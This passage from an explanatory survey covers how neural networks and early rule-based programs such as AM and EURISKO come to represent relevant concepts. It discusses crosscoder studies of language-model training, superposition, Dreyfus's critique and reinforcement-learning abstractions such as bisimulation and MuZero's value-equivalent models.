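Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, concentrated on the features that matter for grammatical agreement. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. They fitted a crosscoder to three checkpoints and estimated how much removing each feature would weaken the model's preference for the right verb. A feature's relative effect at a checkpoint is

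|effect at that checkpoint| ÷ (sum of |effect| over all three checkpoints)

A value of 1 means that the feature mattered only at that checkpoint. Some examples show how the important features changed:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
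| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

During training, features for whole classes of words replaced detectors for particular word pieces. The last two features gained most of their importance after accuracy had levelled off, so, as in late generalisation, the network's internals kept changing while its performance stayed much the same. One exception to the trend was a detector for the noun "woman", which mattered at 1 billion tokens, hardly at all at 4 billion, and again at the end.

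Bayazit and colleagues saw a similar trend in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. Many of its early features, such as a detector for the main verb of an English sentence, were specific to one language. By the end of training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most important agreement features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features Hindi shared with the others were for punctuation and brackets.

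Some shared meanings were present early, however. One feature responded to words for "boss" in five languages and was equally important at the first two checkpoints. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) also found that another multilingual model, EuroLLM, developed shared codes for concepts early and that these improved with further training. They took the model's internal code for a concept from text in one language, inserted it while the model was translating something else, and checked whether the translation changed to match.

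Bayazit and colleagues labelled features by hand, usually choosing from the ten with the largest effects at each checkpoint. They found early features harder to interpret than late ones. If they missed a general meaning in some early features, the move from specific to general would look stronger than it was. They also estimated most effects from gradients instead of removing each feature, though they used removals to check the method.

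### Whether the loss acts first

Crosscoders show when features form, but not why. If errors drive the process, the loss should be sensitive to a concept's directions before the concept becomes easy to read. Wang and colleagues tested this with Concept Energy, which compares the share of the loss gradient that falls on a concept's directions with the share for a meaningless control.

They first train a probe for a concept, such as part of speech. The probe's weights pick out a few directions in a layer's activity, which we can collect in a grid *U*. Next, they calculate the gradient *g* at many places in a text. This is a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would change if each unit's activity changed. Multiplying every number in *g* by every other gives a grid, *gg*ᵀ, and averaging these grids over *N* places gives the average gradient outer product:

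*G* = (1/*N*) Σ *gg*ᵀ

*G* records which directions the loss is most sensitive to. (The kernel machines that generalised late on modular addition used a similar matrix to decide how to stretch their inputs.) The concept's share of the total is

*π* = Σ‖*U*ᵀ*g*‖² / Σ‖*g*‖² = tr(*U*ᵀ*GU*) / tr(*G*)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and tr adds up the numbers on a grid's diagonal. A concept with more directions would capture more of the gradient by chance. If it has *k* directions in a layer of *d* units, random directions would capture *k*/*d* on average, so Wang and colleagues calculate

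engagement = log₂(*π* ÷ (*k*/*d*))

They then do the same for a control probe, trained to predict random labels for the same words, and subtract:

Concept Energy = engagement(real) − engagement(control)

For example, ten directions in a layer of 1,000 units would capture 1% of the gradient by chance. If a concept's directions capture 8%, its engagement is log₂ 8 = 3. If the control's directions capture 2%, the control's engagement is 1. The Concept Energy is then 2, so the concept's directions capture four times as much of the gradient as the control's.

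Wang and colleagues followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Five concerned word frequencies, four concerned grammar, and three concerned meaning, such as whether a noun names an animal or a place. For each concept, they compared the timing of the first clear peak in Concept Energy with that of the steepest gain in readability, measured by the probe's selectivity. In Pythia-410M, the peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts and at about the same time for part of speech. In Pythia-1B, it came first for nine, at about the same time for two, and slightly later for part of speech.

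We would expect this order if the loss helps to build concepts, and it would be harder to explain if concepts were only side effects of changes elsewhere in the network. But the result depends on how one dates the energy. Nearly half of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and choosing the first favours an early date. Using the highest peak instead reduces the number of concepts that follow this order to eight in the smaller model and seven in the larger. Using the point at which half of a concept's total energy has accumulated reduces it to four in each.

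Even if Concept Energy reliably rose before a concept formed, that would not prove it caused the concept to form. Because the formula squares the gradients, pushes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. That suits a distinction such as singular versus plural, which needs opposite pushes for different words, but high energy can also come from pushes that cancel out over training and produce no concept. Wang and colleagues warn against treating Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. A direct test would block the part of the gradient that falls on a concept's directions during training and see whether the concept still formed at the same point.

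### Broad categories first

Other studies seem to find the opposite of the move from specific to general. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) examined how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, learned about verbs. The next word after "gave it to the" is usually a recipient, such as "public" or "family", while the next word after "went to the" is usually a place, such as "airport". A model could learn to expect recipients separately for "give", "sell" and "grant" and only later treat these verbs alike, or it could learn the pattern for the whole class at once.

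Jian and Manning averaged the model's next-word predictions for each verb and compared every pair of verbs using a score that is zero when their averaged predictions are identical. Differences between the giving verbs and the motion verbs appeared about 50 steps before differences within either class. For two other classes, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", both kinds of difference appeared together. Individual verbs did not separate first in any case. They did separate first in a simple model that only counted which words occurred with each verb, so the class-first order is not an inevitable result of the text alone.

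The 50-step lead could be partly due to a difference in sensitivity between the two measures. Jian and Manning detected class differences with a statistical test, which can pick up a small but consistent gap, while they tracked individual verbs with an average that has to rise visibly.

In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found a clearer separation in an artificial language. Every sentence in the language has a word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order, with a filler word at the beginning or end. Each category has 40 words. The Q words are divided into two groups of 20, and each group of 20 is divided into two groups of 10. The P word determines which group of 10 the Q word must come from.

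The researchers trained 100 tiny transformers, each with one layer and four numbers per word, and tracked how much probability the models gave to Q as a whole, to the correct half of Q and to the correct quarter. The three probabilities rose one after another, from broadest group to narrowest. Because the groups are nested, a broader group's probability can never be lower than a narrower one's, but all three would have risen together if a model had learned the correct quarter directly. Early in training, one model's top 40 predictions after a P word were exactly the 40 Q words, but the quarters were mixed up, and some words that never followed that P word ranked above ones that did. The pattern held when the researchers changed the order of the categories.

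### Whether the studies conflict

The studies disagree less than it first appears, because they measured different things:

| Study | What the researchers measured | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | When internal features peaked | Features with low complexity scores |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Which internal features affected agreement | Detectors for particular word pieces |
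| Jian and Manning | Next-word predictions | Differences between verb classes |
| Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott | Next-word predictions and, in one model, the vectors for each word | The broadest categories |

A concept can be both abstract and simple. "Noun" covers thousands of words, but a network can often recognise a noun from the word alone, whereas an induction feature also depends on the earlier text. Jian and Manning's model learned whole classes together, but it also learned simpler patterns first. Within 100 steps it learned whether a verb takes an object. It learned the verb classes after 100 steps and relative clauses, which link words further apart, after about 1,000. Jian and Manning caution that the frequency of each construction might explain this sequence.

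A network's predictions can also be general when the features behind them are specific. If a network has separate detectors for "vans", "women" and many other plural nouns, and each makes a plural verb more likely, the network will predict plural verbs after plural nouns in general, even though no single feature represents plural nouns as a class. This may account for some of the difference between Bayazit's results and Jian and Manning's, but it doesn't explain the artificial-language result, where the word vectors separated into broad categories first.

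Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found that deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns first, whether or not they are the broadest, and this may explain that case better. In the artificial language, every permitted sentence is equally common, so the broadest categories are also the strongest patterns. In ordinary text, a common word ending may be a stronger pattern than a rare grammatical class. The same learning process could therefore produce broad categories first in the artificial language and narrow detectors first in ordinary text. This remains a hypothesis because nobody in these studies measured how strong the patterns were.

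Dates based on a model's output can mislead as well. A model turns its last hidden layer into predictions through a final set of weights, the readout, which is also still being trained. He et al. found that by step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe on the last hidden layer could predict almost perfectly whether the next verb should be singular or plural, while the model's own predictions were still at chance. When they raised only the readout's learning rate in small models, the output caught up with the hidden layer sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. If a behaviour appears early in training, its date may therefore mark when the model learned to express a distinction that had formed some time before.

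### Features or single units

Crosscoders are based on the idea that a network's individual units are the wrong things to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a unit in the image network Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation for these mixed responses was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

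A layer with 768 units, the width of Pythia-160M, can have at most 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more at nearly right angles. Features represented by these nearly perpendicular directions interfere little if only a few are active at a time. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder lists 98,304 features for such a layer, but the researchers chose that number, so it is not evidence of superposition.

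A unit that responds to several features isn't enough to show superposition either, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, two units could represent two features, one that raises both units and one that raises the first and lowers the second. Each unit responds to both features, but the features are at right angles and don't outnumber the units.

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main examples. Cammarata had helped to find some of those examples, and now thinks that most units have one main function or a few related ones. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata attributes the cat-and-car unit's behaviour to a V shape that cats and cars share.

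Cammarata calls the usual pattern "recursive generalization", in which a unit first detects one thing, then comes to detect others that derive from it. One unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". When Cammarata retrained the image network with a better architecture but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the units in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. Smaller versions had units for broader categories rather than units that mixed unrelated things. They had one unit for cars in general, where larger versions had separate units for many kinds of car. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of units, the smaller networks should have had more units that mixed unrelated things.

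The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of units have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, counting positive and negative activity separately. These figures depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as a single job. The second is harder to judge because people can find a connection between almost any two things, a problem Räz raised about interpreting units by eye. Predicting when a unit will be active is a better test. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that units in language models are only sparsely active, that short descriptions fit them, and that researchers can predict when they will be active.

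The replies were mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. *Methodological disaster zone*, an earlier commentary by Potts, also faults the rival method, repeating the criticism that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of interpretability methods. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because knowing what each unit responds to doesn't explain how millions of them work together.

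If Cammarata is right, the experiments that removed crosscoder features still show that the model relied on that activity, but the estimates of when features formed need to be rechecked. A crosscoder might list "iy" and "do it yourself" as two features that formed thousands of steps apart, while someone following the unit would see a single concept that formed early and kept growing.

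## Programs with hand-written rules for what matters

The networks described so far learned which distinctions to draw. In the 1970s and 1980s, some researchers instead wrote explicit rules for what makes an idea worth pursuing. The best-known result is AM, a program that Lenat (1976) designed to discover mathematical concepts.

AM started with 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, such as union, deletion and equality. It had no concept of number or of proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, including its definition, its examples and its worth, a score from 0 to 1,000. Most slots were blank at first. AM spent all its time filling them in, which sometimes meant creating a new concept with blank slots of its own. (Lenat calls any such record a concept, including those that turned out to be useless.)

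About 250 rules of thumb guided this work. One rule was to try loosening the definition of any concept with very few examples. Another was to create a new concept whenever some, but not most, examples of one concept were also examples of a second. Others rated how interesting something was. A collection, for example, counted as very interesting if all its members were mildly interesting in exactly the same way.

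Every task that a rule proposed went onto an agenda, along with the reasons for it and a rating for each reason. AM always took the task with the highest priority, which it calculated as

priority = (√(Σ*R*²) ÷ 1,000) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*)

The *R*'s are the ratings of the reasons, and *A*, *F* and *C* are the worths of the type of action, the slot and the concept. The first factor could not exceed 1. Suppose the task of checking the examples of prime numbers has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The first factor is then 0.648. If checking has a worth of 100, examples 700 and primes 800, the second factor is 630, so the priority is 408. The priority also determined how long AM would work on the task, in this case about 41 seconds of computing time.

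Lenat chose the concepts' starting worths and wrote the formula each rule used to rate its reasons. AM could raise or lower a concept's worth, but only by following his rules. It had no outside goal, such as winning a game, to test those rules against.

### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

AM began developing the concept of number after it compared random pairs of lists and found that hardly any were equal. Because it had so few examples, one of its rules generated looser versions of equality, including one that required only that two lists be the same size.

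A rule called CANONIZE then combined the two tests. It searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would become equal, and found that replacing every element with the symbol T worked. The lists (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both became (T, T, T). AM now had one standard list of T's for each size, and Lenat renamed these lists "Numbers".

AM's existing operations became arithmetic when it restricted them to these collections. For example, joining two T's to three T's gives five T's, which is addition. AM reached multiplication in four different ways, and it raised multiplication's worth because of this coincidence. It then reversed multiplication to get factors, which it used to define divisors.

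AM applied another rule, to examine extreme cases, and looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one. The numbers with three divisors were all perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM put the probability of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the worth of "numbers with two divisors", which Lenat named "Primes", from 100 to 600.

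AM then listed the ways to write a number as a product. For 12, these are 12 itself, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. In each case it examined, exactly one of the products contained only primes, and AM proposed that this holds for every number above 1, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. A similar search through sums led it to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but AM printed a warning that this would be "cute but useless". When asked why, it printed that it had defined primes using divisors, so conjectures about primes and multiplication were likely to be useful, while those about primes and addition were not.

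By the end of a run, AM had about 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that around 25 of the new ones were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers, such as the set of even primes, which has only one member. His log of AM's best run shows the user supplying better procedures for finding square roots, factors and divisors, although Lenat writes that AM received no help during that run. AM had already defined all three, so the procedures made it faster without giving it the concepts.

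### Changing the judgements

Since Lenat's judgements were explicit, he could change them and see what happened:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Every starting concept given a worth of 200 | Much the same major discoveries, in about three times the time |
| Random choice among the top 20 tasks | About three times slower |
| Random choice from the whole agenda, with starting worths of 200 | At least 100 times slower |
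| Equality removed | AM never reached numbers |

The exact worth scores mattered little because AM soon raised them for concepts that proved productive. The reasons that kept good tasks near the top of the agenda mattered much more, and so did having the right starting concepts.

### Why AM stalled

AM's performance got worse as it moved away from sets. It had few rules specific to its new concepts, so it had to apply rules meant for objects in general to numbers. It defined exponentiation but found no obvious properties and dropped it. It also stopped exploring numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way. When a user had it continue, it found that the odd numbers of this kind are exactly those that are 2 more than an odd prime.

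Mathematicians who enter a new field gradually learn what is worth attention there. Lenat's program AM could not write its own rules for what is worth attention. Lenat and Brown identify this as AM's ultimate limitation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. The obvious remedy was to let the program explore rules the way it had explored sets, but this proved much harder than Lenat expected.

Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that AM's concepts were pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so a small edit often produced another sensible concept. For example, giving multiplication the same number twice turns it into squaring. But similar edits to a rule of thumb nearly always produced a useless rule.

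*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives an example of how changing a rule can fail when the rule omits the reason behind it. Three rules say to use lime on spills of sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, we could replace "lime" with "lye" in all three. The new rules work for acetic and hydrochloric acid, which only need neutralising, but not for sulphuric acid. Lime also reacts with sulphuric acid to form a compound that doesn't dissolve, while lye doesn't form such a compound. The original rule left out this reason for using lime, so we couldn't tell from the rule alone that the substitution would fail.

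Lenat's next program, EURISKO, stored rules in a new language that split each rule into dozens of slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Lenat had developed this language over several years, "partly by design and partly by evolution", until small edits to the slots usually produced meaningful rules. The program could now write some of its own rules, but only because people had built much of the necessary judgement into the vocabulary. EURISKO worked in eight areas, including number theory, chip design and the design of naval fleets for a game, and Lenat reports that it discovered some powerful new rules and designs. It could also modify the code that controlled it, though Lenat says that this "always resulted in bugs".

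### A step that worked only once

In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO and found another reason for AM's failure. A program that only combines its starting concepts soon runs out of interesting combinations, so it must also be able to form new concepts from the ones it has made. Haase calls this requirement closure. Closure is stricter than ordinary reuse, because a concept can be useful in several tasks without being suitable for building further concepts.

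AM's rule for overlapping concepts meets the requirement. If some examples of one category also belong to another, the rule creates a third category for the overlap and can then apply to that new category.

CANONIZE doesn't meet it. AM used it only once, to get from collections to numbers, and Haase argues that it could not have worked a second time. It recognised only a few ways to group things, all involving simple changes to lists, such as reordering, adding or deleting elements. Once it had turned lists into rows of identical T's, they had no structure left for it to work on. A version that could take its own output might have grouped numbers by their remainders, which leads to the modular arithmetic that later networks learned. Other rules used the numbers to get AM as far as primes, but AM could not repeat the kind of step that had taken it from sets to arithmetic.

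Haase also questions whether AM had really formed the concept of number. The collection (T, T, T) can stand for the class of all three-member collections, but it is not that class, and Lenat made the connection himself when he named the result "Numbers". Haase concedes that some would call this complaint merely philosophical. Joining rows of T's gives correct sums whatever anyone calls them. But the name can lead readers to credit the program with a more general concept than it had, much as a human label can make a unit in an image network seem to detect something more specific than it does.

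In Haase's own program, CYRANO, the corresponding step creates the classes themselves, such as the class of all lists with five elements. Operations carry over to the new level, so joining lists becomes adding numbers. In principle, CYRANO could then group these classes into further classes, but it had not yet done so when Haase wrote.

Closure also makes it harder to choose which concepts to pursue. If new concepts can be used to build further ones, the number of possible concepts grows exponentially with each round, and most are worthless. CYRANO could discard groupings whose classes overlapped too much to distinguish anything, but Haase had only speculative ideas about how to choose among the rest.

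### Dreyfus on relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that better rules would never solve this problem. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) argues that a program cannot get a sense of what matters from additional facts. If we add to its description of a hammer that hammers are for hammering, then according to Dreyfus, who follows Martin Heidegger, we have just added another meaningless fact. The fact leaves out how a hammer relates to nails, to the purpose of building something and to the skill of using a hammer. The program would still have to work out when the fact was relevant.

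Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, suggested organising facts into "frames" for typical situations, such as a birthday party, with each frame listing the facts that normally matter in that situation. But to choose the right frame, the program first has to identify which features of its surroundings are relevant to whether it is at a birthday party. If this takes another frame, the program needs a way to choose that one too, and so on without end.

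AM avoided this regress because Lenat attached each rule to a concept, such as "operation", and the rule applied to everything that fell under that concept. This works in elementary mathematics, where a program can check exactly whether something is an operation. Everyday life has no such exact categories. Dreyfus complains that early AI researchers avoided the problem by building "micro-worlds", artificial settings in which they had decided in advance which few features could matter. His description fits AM's world of sets quite well.

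The regress arises only if every act of recognition needs another explicit rule, but a trained image network can recognise a birthday party without looking up a description of one. So the argument is strong against systems that rely on written rules for everything, but it doesn't show that no machine could learn what is relevant.

Dreyfus's criticism extends beyond written rules to Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots, which worked without internal models of the world but responded only to a fixed set of features. He makes a similar complaint about Pengi, a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman that played a video game. When a block of ice came close, a rule triggered a response such as kicking it, and the program never learned to respond to anything new. Dreyfus prefers Maurice Merleau-Ponty's picture of a learner who draws finer distinctions whenever a response goes badly. Learning by reward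 provides roughly this kind of feedback, though Dreyfus had objected in 2002 that such a learner might not see the same similarities that people do.

### The case for written rules

Hand-written rules have the advantage that people can read them. A user could ask AM why it had created a concept and get an answer in English, and Lenat could delete one concept and see what AM no longer discovered. Researchers need probes, crosscoders and interventions to learn anything comparable about a neural network.

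In practice, AM was not fully transparent. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) describe its techniques as "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. Lenat acknowledges that users had to ask their questions quickly, before AM discarded the information it needed to answer. Many of the rules were also so tangled together in the code that he couldn't easily measure what each contributed.

AM's discoveries are a better argument for written rules. Primes are a concept even in the strict sense, because AM reused them to study both products and sums. The rules also worked outside arithmetic. When Lenat added some basic concepts from geometry but no new rules, AM arrived at congruent and similar triangles. Written rules can also lead to something important that their author dismissed. AM spent a long time on numbers with unusually many divisors, which Lenat considered a distraction, but they turned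 out to have an interesting pattern. He later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied the same numbers in 1915.

Lenat also accepts that his rules and starting concepts in some sense "encode" what AM found. AM fits Fodor's view of learning much better than the networks do, because it built "prime number" explicitly out of concepts it already had. In Rule and Piantadosi's terms, much of the information needed to specify primes was already in the program, and Lenat knew what a prime number was when he put it there.

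## How feedback from a goal selects what to represent

AM judged what deserved attention using about 250 rules that Lenat had written in advance. A program can also learn what matters from how well it achieves a goal. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, observes what happens and sometimes receives a number called a reward. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. These numbers contain nothing about pawns or king safety. If the program develops features for such things, its learning procedure must have used a single number to choose them from a huge range of possible features.

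### From reward to value

A reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it. The agent therefore learns the value of each situation, which is an estimate of all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

*V*(*s*) = average of (*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …)

Here *s* is the situation, the *r*'s are the rewards at the steps that follow, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Each time the agent moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it can check the old estimate against a slightly better informed one:

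*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

This is the temporal-difference error. It is positive when a step turned out better than predicted and negative when it turned out worse. (Backpropagation's error signals have the same symbol, but there a positive number means that the unit's input should fall.)

Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, lead in that order to an exit. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, *γ* is 0.9, and all values start at zero. The first time the agent steps from C to the exit, *δ* is 1, so C's value rises. Once C's value reaches 1, a step from B to C gives *δ* = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, even though that step earns no reward. B's value rises to 0.9, and then A's rises to 0.81. After that, a step towards the exit produces no error, while a step back from C to B gives *δ* = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19.

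With many situations, a table of values becomes impossibly long, so a network calculates *V* from the input. Each weight then changes by

Δ*w* = *η* · *δ* · ∂*V*(*s*)/∂*w*

Backpropagation computes the last factor, as before. The training target is the sum *r* + *γV*(*s*′) instead of a right answer provided from outside, as in ordinary training. Much of that sum is the network's own estimate of the next state's value.

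Errors in predicting reward shape which features a network learns to represent. If a hidden unit tends to be active when outcomes are better than predicted, the errors keep changing its weights in the same direction. If it responds to something unrelated to reward, such as the colour of the wallpaper, it is active about equally often when outcomes are better and worse than predicted, so the changes largely cancel.

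### A network that learned to ignore most of its input

*Goal-Directed Feature Learning* (Weber and Triesch, 2009) tested this with an image of 12 by 6 pixels, divided into two square halves. Each half contained one horizontal and one vertical bar, each two pixels long. Each action by the network moved all four bars up, down, left or right, but each bar had a 20% chance of staying put, so their positions gradually became unrelated. A bar that left one side of its half came back on the opposite side.

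In the first phase, the network received a reward of 1 whenever the horizontal bar in the upper half reached a particular position, wherever the other three bars were. Each bar had 36 possible positions, so the four together had about 1.7 million combinations, far too many to list. The network also couldn't succeed by learning only the rewarded position, because it had to learn which way to move the bar from every other position.

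The network had 36 hidden units, and only the one whose weights best matched the image became active. After each action, the weight from pixel *n* to the active unit changed in proportion to

*δ* · *I*ₙ

where *I*ₙ is the pixel's brightness. A good surprise therefore made the active unit more responsive to the current image, and a bad one made it less so. The program also kept each unit's weights at a constant overall length, so that no unit could win every time.

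After 100,000 trials, most hidden units responded to the upper horizontal bar, each at a different position. However, positions far from the rewarded one had no unit of their own, and a few units had stray weights for vertical bars or for the lower half. The trained network took about five steps on average to reach the reward, compared with more than 50 when acting at random. The best possible average, allowing for failed moves, is a little under four.

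These units are representations in the strict sense, because the image could affect the network's actions only through them. Weber and Triesch also derived a rule that follows the gradient more closely by accounting for each unit's outgoing weights. This rule reduced the average to four steps, even though its hidden units matched the bars less clearly.

### Which distinctions a goal needs

The bars show that feedback can pick out a relevant feature, but not how to decide in general which features are relevant. State abstraction, which treats different situations as the same when the difference doesn't matter for the goal, has an exact answer. We can merge situations *s* and *t* if, for every action *a*,

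*r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*t*, *a*)

*P*(*C* | *s*, *a*) = *P*(*C* | *t*, *a*) for every merged group *C*

States in the same group must have the same immediate reward and the same probability of ending up in each group. The coarsest grouping that satisfies both conditions is called bisimulation.

The groups can be found step by step, even though the definition seems circular because it uses the groups to define the groups. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) describes a procedure that starts with every situation in one group and splits the group wherever rewards differ. It then splits any group whose situations differ in how likely an action is to lead to each group, and repeats this until nothing more splits.

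Take a corridor of 12 cells with a lamp that is green, red, blue or white and never changes colour during a run. There are 12 × 4 = 48 situations. The agent can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. One end pays 1 for every step the agent spends there. How many of the 48 situations the agent has to tell apart depends on the rule for paying:

| Which end pays | Groups needed by bisimulation | Groups needed if only the best action counts |
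|---|---|---|
| Always the left | 12 | 1 |
| The left under green, the right under any other colour | 24 | 2 |
| The left under green, neither under any other colour | 13 | 1 |

In the first version, colour makes no difference, so the agent only needs to distinguish the 12 positions. In the second, it must also distinguish green from red, blue and white, which still count as one colour. The third needs 13 groups, one more than the first. Splitting separates the rewarded cell under green, then the cell next to it, and so on until all 12 positions under green are separate. The other 36 situations stay in one group because nothing the agent does in them will ever earn a reward, so even its position doesn't matter.

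The second version would need only 12 groups if we renamed the actions "towards the rewarded end" and "away from it", because the two halves of the problem are mirror images. Similarly, "mine" and "yours" let one rule work for both players in the Othello network.

The 2022 thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* places bisimulation at the fine end of a range of abstractions and grouping by best action at the coarse end. It concentrates on the fine end, and the corridor example suggests why. An agent that already knows it should always go left doesn't need to distinguish between cells, but it could not have learned this with all the cells in one group. Averaged over all 12 cells, a step left and a step right each earn 1/12 and lead back to the same group, so neither looks better. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the kinds of grouping that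 are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The list includes grouping by best action and its value, but not grouping by best action alone.

Bisimulation can also be too fine. If two cells lead to the paying end with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51, it keeps them apart for ever, and in practice such numbers are only estimates. Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a distance:

*d*(*s*, *t*) = the largest value, over all actions, of (1 − *γ*) · |difference in reward| + *γ* · (difference in outcomes)

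The difference in outcomes is the smallest total shift that turns one set of probabilities into the other, where each shift is the probability moved multiplied by the distance between the two situations. The distance between two situations is zero only if bisimulation would merge them. With *γ* at 0.9 and equal rewards, the two cells are at most 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so a designer could merge them and accept a small loss.

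### Models that predict only value

Some agents learn a model of their surroundings so that they can plan ahead. The obvious way to train this model is to have it predict the next observation, which requires it to learn about everything visible. In Weber and Triesch's task, it would have to track all four bars.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a weaker requirement. A model is value equivalent if, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, the average of *r* + *γV*(*s*′) is the same under the model as in the real environment. In the first version of the corridor, a model could wrongly predict that the agent will see the lamp turn purple at every second step and still be perfectly good for planning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a misspecified model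 that remains correct about value. Grimm and colleagues found that models trained this way can outperform models of the same capacity trained to predict observations.

The best-known example is MuZero, which matched the game-playing program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi while planning with a model it had learned. One part of MuZero turns the current position into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A third predicts the value and the likely moves. Training compares the rewards, values and moves predicted over several steps with better estimates, but no term in the loss compares the internal state with the board.

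*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects MuZero's training to this theory, but a suitable loss doesn't guarantee a value-equivalent model. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on two small control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted reward accurately over one or two steps, but the errors grew with every further step, even when the agent chose the actions. The errors were larger for action sequences the agent rarely took.

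The researchers tested how much this affects planning by letting the agents search without favouring moves their policy already preferred. In Breakout and in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the search failed completely. In the third task, balancing a pole on a cart, it partly worked, but much less well than the same search using the true rules. MuZero normally avoids the problem because its learned policy steers the search towards familiar moves, where the model is more accurate.

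Goal feedback therefore selects features for the behaviour that produced the data, and these may not include all the features the goal requires. If a better strategy depends on a distinction that the current strategy never uses, training has not yet made that distinction useful. This is an inference from the errors in predicted value, since He and colleagues did not look for missing features inside the models.

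### When the goal changes

A code that leaves out everything irrelevant to one goal can be useless for the next. An agent trained on the first version of the corridor may keep only its position, and if the reward rule changes to that of the second version, it has to learn about the lamp from scratch. An agent trained on the second version could switch to either of the others without learning new distinctions, because its 24 groups are enough for all three versions.

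Weber and Triesch changed the rewarded bar three times, once every 100,000 trials. After a change, the old strategy did no better than random movement. Negative errors then weakened the old features, and most of the hidden units switched to the new bar, but some kept features from earlier phases. The network matched its first-phase performance again with the learning rule that followed the gradient more closely, but not with the simple rule.

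A concept has to help with more than one task, but feedback from a single goal doesn't select for features that do. Weber and Triesch's network represents the upper horizontal bar, but this representation hardly qualifies as a concept. Training on several goals at once should help, because the network then has to keep every distinction that any of the goals requires.

People seem to change what they represent much faster. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews an experiment in which monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. The dots were the same in both tasks, but activity in the prefrontal cortex depended on the task. In another study, people in a brain scanner imagined using various objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Activity in several brain areas reflected how useful each object was for the current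 goal more than which object it was.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, build a theory around this dependence. They define a goal as a ranking of possible patterns of experience, and call each group of patterns that rank equally a telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. Suppose there are six routes from your home to the park. If you only want to get there, all six belong to one state. If you also want coffee on the way, they split into two states, one for the routes that pass the café and one for the routes that don't.

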